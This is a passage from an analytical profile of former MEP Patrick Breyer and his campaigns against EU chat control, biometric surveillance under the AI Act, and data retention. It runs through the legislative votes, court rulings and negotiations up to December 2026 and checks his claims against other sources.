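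The text differed from the Commission's proposal in several ways. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, detection would require a court order, issued only as a last resort and for a limited time. The order would have to target individuals or groups reasonably suspected of links to abuse material, and end-to-end encrypted messages would be exempt. Services aimed at children would have to block unsolicited messages unless the user agreed to receive them. A new EU centre would help companies and the police, and companies that broke the rules could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

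The text also contained concessions that Breyer did not dwell on in his press releases. Agence Europe's *With their political agreement on online child sexual abuse material* quotes the clause on suspicion, under which even an "indirect or remote" link to abuse material could be enough if there was objective evidence for it. Courts could order searches for new images as well as known ones, so the error-prone classifiers would still be used on suspects. The negotiators left grooming out of detection orders, but the Commission would have to reconsider this within three years.

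In *Historic agreement on child sexual abuse proposal (CSAR)*, Breyer called the result a "historic success", though not a perfect one, and credited the public protests as well as the negotiators. It is hard to say how much of the result was his work. The text contained his main demands, and he had campaigned for them longer and more loudly than most. But Zarzalejos, who belonged to the largest group, led the negotiations, and every group supported the compromise. The Council's legal service had also helped the critics by raising "serious legal concerns" about detection orders earlier that year.

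The mandate only set out what Parliament would ask for. Trilogue, the negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, could not begin until the governments agreed on their own position, which they had not done when Breyer left. Meanwhile, the temporary law allowing voluntary scanning of private messages was about to expire. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1307* (2024) extended it to 3 April 2026. Parliament was helping to prolong the scanning by April, although it had voted the previous November to phase it out.

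### The suit against Meta

Breyer also tried to stop the scanning in court. In May 2022, two days before the Commission presented its proposal, he sued Meta's Irish subsidiary in Kiel over the scanning of his Facebook messages. He argued that the temporary law violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and that private companies should not do the work of the police. Meta replied that even indiscriminate data processing could be proportionate in the fight against serious crime.

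The Kiel Regional Court never decided who was right. On 4 April 2024 it dismissed the suit as inadmissible, for three reasons:

- **The wrong country.** The court placed the centre of Breyer's interests in Brussels, where he worked and had a flat, although he also owned a flat in Kiel and had family there. He could not sue at home as a consumer either, because he had set up his Facebook page for the 2019 election campaign.
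- **An unclear request.** Breyer wanted to ban all automated analysis of his messages, including searches that had nothing to do with child abuse. The court thought this too vague to enforce.
- **No need for a ruling.** He could switch on end-to-end encryption himself, and the judges held that he was pursuing a political campaign, for which a civil court was the wrong place.

The point about encryption has a weakness. According to the judgment, users could switch on encryption only after the first message in a chat, so a citizen who wrote to Breyer for the first time always did so without it. The other two reasons are harder to dismiss. The court had warned him at the hearing that he needed to show his life was centred in Kiel, but he offered no evidence. His mandate counted against him in this case, whereas in his earlier complaint against data retention he had used his seat in the Landtag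 to show how badly the law affected him.

Breyer's press release on the ruling mentions encryption and the political campaign but omits the questions of jurisdiction and wording. On 16 May 2024 he wrote that he was appealing to the Higher Regional Court. It is unclear what became of the appeal. His profile page lists chat control among his current cases, but it also lists the iBorderCtrl case, which ended in 2023.

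Meta had meanwhile given Breyer part of what he wanted. In December 2023, without a court order, it began to introduce end-to-end encryption on Messenger by default and stopped scanning the chats this covered.

### Facial recognition and the AI Act

In the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, Breyer demanded a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces, meaning cameras linked to software that identifies passers-by from their faces or how they walk. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted for a complete ban on doing this in real time. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) traces this position to a deal among all seven political groups. An attempt by the conservative EPP to allow exceptions failed. An amendment that Breyer supported, which would have banned software that monitors people's behaviour, also failed,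 by 277 votes to 306 with 38 abstentions, according to his *Historic vote* (2023).

The governments then got their exceptions in trilogue. Under the final law, the police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to avert a specific threat to life or of terrorism, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*, the EPP had argued for exceptions with terrorist attacks and missing people in mind. A camera may find someone in a crowd faster than an officer could in such cases. Breyer answered that the software has to scan every face to find one, and that the more than 6,000 people sought under European arrest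 warrants were a ready excuse for permanent surveillance. He is right that the software has to scan everyone, but whether its use becomes permanent depends on how strictly the courts apply the limits on time and place.

Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Pirates (2024) announced that day that their members would vote against it. This put Breyer at odds with his own group, Greens/EFA, which welcomed the law in *AI Act*, although it thought the protection against facial recognition "could have been more robust".

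### The ePrivacy reform

Breyer also negotiated for his group on the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission had proposed in 2017 to replace the directive of 2002. In *Ex-Pirate MEP Patrick Breyer continues battle for privacy*, an interview with Armangau, he blamed the long delay mainly on lobbying by companies such as Google. They opposed a ban on tracking walls, which shut people out of a website unless they agree to be tracked. The other obstacle was the Council's wish to write data retention into the new law. Breyer saw no point in a reform that left people with less privacy than before, and in August 2024 he thought the Commission might withdraw the proposal.

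In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed ePrivacy Regulation because it saw no prospect of an agreement. The ban on tracking walls that Breyer wanted therefore did not become law. But the old ePrivacy Directive remained in force, including the confidentiality rules that the EU's Court of Justice had relied on when it ruled against general data retention.

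## What has he done since leaving the European Parliament?

Breyer did not stand in the European election of June 2024. The Pirates fell from four seats to one, held by the Czech member Markéta Gregorová, and the German party lost its only seat. In his interview with Armangau that summer, Breyer said the result had surprised the party, so he had polled his followers. They blamed the party's low visibility and a campaign that hardly touched on technology or fundamental rights. Many thought it more urgent to stop the far right or defend the EU's climate policy. His followers can only guess why others stopped voting for the party, but their answers fit an election in which digital policy played little part.

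He also feared that nobody in the new Parliament would take up digital rights, and he knew of no other group that had appointed a negotiator for chat control. But Gregorová took over the file for the Greens, and by late 2026 governments were complaining that Parliament's negotiators would not give way.

Breyer went back to work as a civil judge in Germany. His website describes him as a "digital freedom fighter" and former member of the European Parliament, and mentions no current party office. His press releases describe him as a civil rights activist and former MEP, not as a judge. German law allows judges to be politically active as long as they do not endanger public confidence in their independence. Civil judges do not try people accused of sharing abuse images, so his campaign should rarely overlap with his cases. It could still do so, because his suit against Meta over the scanning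 of messages also went to a civil court.

### Campaigning without a seat

Without a vote or a place in the negotiations, Breyer publishes documents, explains them and urges people to write to those who decide. For example, his website hosts *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), an English text of an internal German report on a meeting of the member states' ambassadors. Before another round of talks, he posted a list of how each government was likely to vote. It listed seven as undecided, including Germany, Belgium and Italy, so readers could see where an email might make a difference.

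Breyer often posts the same message in several languages, and the versions do not always match. On 14 October 2026 he wrote in English that private chats "reported" under the temporary scanning law were ending up "in systems", without saying whose. In the other versions he named the American company Palantir. In Spanish, French and Italian he wrote "scanned" instead of "reported", which would mean far more chats, because companies report only a small part of what they scan.

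The campaign's best-known tool, Fightchatcontrol.eu, is not Breyer's. It lists the positions of governments and members of parliament and helps visitors email them from their own accounts. According to a 2025 version of the site, a Danish software engineer called Joachim built it, pays for it himself and has no ties to any party. In *One-man spam campaign ravages EU ‘chat control’ bill*, Muffett quotes Politico's description of him as a 30-year-old from Aalborg.

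Breyer's role is to direct people to the site, and his own website has linked to its contact tool. In *"Double Threat" to Private Communications*, he credited "civil society" with relaunching the site in June 2026 and claimed no role in running it.

The emails have annoyed some recipients. Lena Düpont, a German MEP who speaks on home affairs for the conservative EPP group, said they were not a dialogue. Thousands of copies of one template show how many people care enough to send it, but not how much they know about the bill.

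### The governments drop compulsory scanning

After more than three years of deadlock in the Council, Denmark, which chaired it in the second half of 2025, gave up on making companies scan messages. Its new proposal removed the detection orders and made the temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent. According to *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025*, the Danish chair was unhappy with it and thought it would weaken child protection, but saw no other way to reach agreement.

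A later draft added that nothing in the law should be read as obliging providers to scan. heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that Breyer called this a partial success. He said the critics had prevented compulsory chat control "through the back door", but he still objected to voluntary mass scanning and to age checks that would end anonymity online.

The Council adopted its position on 26 November 2025. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) explains that platforms would have to assess the risk of someone using their services for abuse, and authorities could order them to remove or block illegal content. According to Euronews (2025), Breyer called the text a "Trojan Horse" because it would make suspicionless scanning permanently lawful.

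The two reactions are compatible, but the later one played down a large concession. The EFF, an American digital rights group on the same side of the dispute, first welcomed the removal of the requirement to scan encrypted messages, then raised its objections. Breyer had a reason to be less pleased, because voluntary scanning had so far depended on a temporary law, and Parliament could stop it each time the law came up for extension.

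### The temporary law lapses and returns

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a two-year extension of the temporary law, which was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In March, members of Parliament voted by a majority of one against the automated assessment of unknown content, according to a post by Breyer that Tsai later added to his blog entry *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March, as the European criminal law journal eucrim reports, and the law lapsed eight days later.

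After the amended text was rejected, Breyer announced the end of chat control. By his own account, the EPP also opposed the text in the final vote, although its leading members wanted scanning to continue. Some of the votes against it therefore probably came from people who thought it allowed too little scanning.

The lapse lasted almost four months. A bill that Parliament rejects at first reading can still proceed if the Commission declines to withdraw it, and in the summer the Council sent its own version back to Parliament for a second reading. Breyer accused Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola of the EPP, of reviving a law that Parliament had rejected.

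At first reading, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast, but at second reading it needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, to reject or amend the Council's text. If it does neither within the time limit, the law passes as the Council wrote it, so members who abstain or stay away help the Council's text pass.

On 9 July 2026, 314 members voted to reject the law, 276 voted to keep it and 17 abstained, according to Breyer's *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*. The other 113 did not vote. The opponents had a majority of those voting but were 47 votes short of the 361 needed to reject the law. An amendment to limit scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary won by 322 votes to 255 but also fell short of 361. Parliament did add an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages.

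The governments adopted the law later that month, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. In *EU governments adopt return of Chat Control 1.0*, Breyer wrote that it had become law "without the approval of the elected European Parliament". The Rhein-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026), using a news agency report, reported that Parliament had voted for the plan. Breyer's account is more accurate, since most of those voting opposed it, but he makes the result sound more irregular than it was. The EU treaties set this threshold for every second reading, and Parliament had used its powers to change the text.

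He has a better case on the timing. He complained that the conservative leadership had scheduled the vote for the last day before the summer break, when many members would be away. EDRi also accused Metsola of bullying Parliament into a third vote in four months. Because absent members count in favour of the Council, the choice of day can decide the result. Still, the absent members were responsible for turning up, and fewer than half of them would have been enough to change the outcome.

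The renewed law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028. It again lets companies search unencrypted private messages for abuse material and grooming. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. Breyer pointed out that companies had never needed this law to scan public posts or files in cloud storage. *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says the law covers cloud files. Breyer's description is more accurate, because the law lifts confidentiality rules that apply to messaging and email services.

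Breyer dismissed the exemption for encrypted messages as "symbolic", since companies did not scan such messages anyway. But Ireland and France criticised it when the Council voted. Ireland, which had just taken over the Council presidency, raised the subject again in the autumn.

### No deal in September

Talks on the permanent law resumed on 29 September 2026 with the sixth trilogue. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the negotiators could not agree on scanning private chats. Parliament wanted searches aimed at particular suspects, while the Council wanted companies to remain free to scan everyone.

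The next day, in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer welcomed the failure of a "dirty deal" and credited public pressure and Parliament's firm stance. The Council's own note suggests another reason. According to Alexandersson's summary in *Chat Control 2* (2026), the Irish chair had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages because the governments disagreed. Some opposed search orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might have accepted limits on voluntary scanning, such as search plans and checks afterwards, but only if these did not hinder or delay the scanning.

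A confidential German report of 18 November, leaked to the press, shows how much the two sides still disagreed. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Others wanted to leave out grooming, and some would have allowed only searches for known images. Parliament also wanted to limit searches to known images and require prior approval.

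The Irish chair had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but the other groups' negotiators refused to support them. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Irish therefore considered approaching the leaders of the political groups directly. Ireland denied contacting them. Gregorová defended the negotiators' stance, arguing that any law allowing mass surveillance would fail in court.

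In July, Breyer said a majority for permanent mass scanning was a "complete pipe dream". The voting rules partly support this. Parliament is still at first reading on the permanent law, so a deal would need only a majority of the votes cast, and a repeat of July's 314 to 276 vote would defeat it. But he also warned that the renewed temporary law would leave governments with no reason to compromise. If the talks fail, voluntary scanning continues until April 2028, which is close to what most governments want.

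### What the December drafts say about encryption

On 1 December 2026, the day before the ambassadors were to discuss a new mandate, Breyer (2026) wrote on Mastodon that governments planned to approve mass scanning of everyone's chats, "mandatory in future, even on encrypted messengers". He also drew attention, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, to an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

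His wording goes further than the published accounts of the drafts. Earlier in 2026, the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. A document from the Council of the EU contains wording against obliging providers to decrypt data or "create access to end-to-end encrypted data". Ireland then proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to Reuter, who cites a leaked paper and a statement by the German lawyers' association DAV.

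The DAV warned that this could allow companies to check messages on users' phones before encryption. This is a serious change, and it makes the exemption Breyer had called symbolic in July look more important than he suggested. Even then, companies would not be required to scan encrypted messages.

The word "mandatory" has some basis elsewhere in the talks. Negotiators were discussing wider detection orders as well as voluntary scanning, and Breyer had warned in June that authorities might require companies to carry out "voluntary" scanning to reduce risk. But neither Reuter nor the DAV describes a general obligation to scan encrypted chats. The wording "possible, even on encrypted messengers" would have matched their accounts.

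The ambassadors met on 2 December. In an article published that afternoon, Reuter did not report the result of the meeting and wrote that an agreement at the trilogue on 8 December was far from certain.

### Germany's plan to store IP addresses

The German government also plans to reintroduce data retention, the subject of Breyer's thesis. The coalition of conservatives and Social Democrats that took office in 2025 agreed to make internet providers store their customers' IP addresses for three months, and the justice ministry published a draft law in December of that year. Unlike the earlier German laws, the draft would not require providers to store records of everyone's calls or locations.

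The plan uses an exception for IP addresses that the EU's Court of Justice left open in 2022. In September 2023 the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, recommended loosening the rules, and Breyer protested that "all dams break" once the state uses data retention to pursue petty crime. In April 2024 the court allowed authorities, under strict conditions, to use such records even against illegal file-sharing. Breyer's central objection from 2005, that the state should not have records kept on people nobody suspects, also applies to the German plan. But judges in both Karlsruhe and Luxembourg have been less receptive to it on IP addresses than on calls and locations.
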